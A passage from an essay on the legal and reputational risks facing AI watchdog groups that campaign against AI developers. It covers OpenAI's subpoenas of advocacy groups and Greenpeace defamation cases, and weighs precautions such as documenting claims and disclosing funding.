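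Calvin estimated that free legal help had saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year, so a legal bill of $30,000 would have taken more than 40 percent of its income. Johnston also tried to buy legal insurance after the subpoena, but every insurer he approached turned him down, with at least one citing the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

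The subpoenas also drew public criticism from within OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, wrote that "this doesn't seem great". SB 53 became law, and The Midas Project later accused OpenAI of breaking it. The subpoenas evidently didn't silence these groups, but nobody knows how many smaller ones decided not to criticise OpenAI after seeing them.

### Risks that need no court

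During its campaign over the Brent Spar, Greenpeace wrongly announced that the disused tank still held about 5,500 tonnes of oil, when the real amount was a small fraction of that. Greenpeace apologised to Shell in September 1995, more than two months after Shell had abandoned its plan to sink the tank. Shell did not revive the plan, but critics of Greenpeace have cited the error ever since.

AI watchdog groups are especially exposed to this risk because they work from incomplete evidence about technical subjects and lack a long track record. They can't avoid the risk by waiting for proof, because the developer usually holds it. The Midas Project couldn't prove what it suspected about Google's Deep Think, but it still got new information by asking questions.

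Suspicion about who is behind a group can damage it as much as an error can. Some of OpenAI's critics wanted the same outcome as Musk, who runs a competitor, and outsiders had little way to check whether he was paying them. A campaign against one developer also tends to help the others, whatever its motives. But an accusation can be true even if it helps a competitor, and campaigners who avoided every accusation that might do so could never criticise anyone in an industry with so few companies.

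Campaigners may also lose the trust of a company's staff. Employees are less likely to talk to a group that publicly attacks their work, and a subpoena for the group's messages gives them another reason to keep quiet. However, Achiam's reaction suggests that employees don't always side with their employer. METR needs developers' permission to work inside their offices, and would risk losing it by joining a protest there. It is probably best for some organisations to campaign against developers and others to work with them, as in the model by Baron, Neale and Rao.

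Finally, campaigns may punish whichever company is most open. Suppose two developers each find ten serious faults in their models, but one publishes eight and the other publishes two. Campaigners who rely on published reports will have four times as much to criticize at the more open company, and both companies will learn to publish less.

If campaigners spared a company because it had disclosed a fault, the company would have less reason to fix the fault. Campaigners can be fairer to companies that disclose faults by also criticising those that don't, as PauseAI did with Google over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Laws such as SB 53 also make it harder for large developers to respond to criticism by publishing nothing.

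### Precautions and whether they help

The most basic precaution is to document every claim. A careful group quotes the exact clause it thinks a company broke and saves a copy of the document, since the company may later revise it. It also says which parts of its case are facts and which are inferences. These records would help in a defamation case, because actual malice is hard to prove against a group that can show what it checked.

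Giving the company a chance to reply before publication has the clearest practical benefit, because the group may discover a mistake while it can still fix it, or get an answer worth publishing, as The Midas Project did from Google. But it also gives the company time to prepare its defence or threaten to sue.

Promptly correcting a false statement limits the harm it causes, and in some states it also reduces the damages a group must pay. But a correction may not prevent a lawsuit. Greenpeace Canada accused Resolute of building roads in protected forest, then withdrew the claim and apologised in March 2013 after finding that it had relied on inaccurate maps. Resolute sued it for defamation a few months later.

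Disclosing funding has a similarly mixed record. The Midas Project's ban on industry money makes it easier to answer the charge that a rival funds its work. But OpenAI subpoenaed it even though its public tax filings already showed its small income, and the San Francisco Foundation's direct assurance about Musk didn't prevent a subpoena either. Publishing every donor's name could also expose people to harassment. A reasonable compromise is to name only large donors.

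Some organisations put their campaigning and fundraising into separate legal bodies, so that someone who sues one can't collect money from the other. But a North Dakota court held Greenpeace Fund liable along with two Greenpeace campaigning organisations.

No study has compared groups that take these precautions with groups that don't, so the evidence consists of cases like these. Johnston's experience gives new groups a practical reason to plan early, because insurers may refuse to cover them once a dispute has begun.
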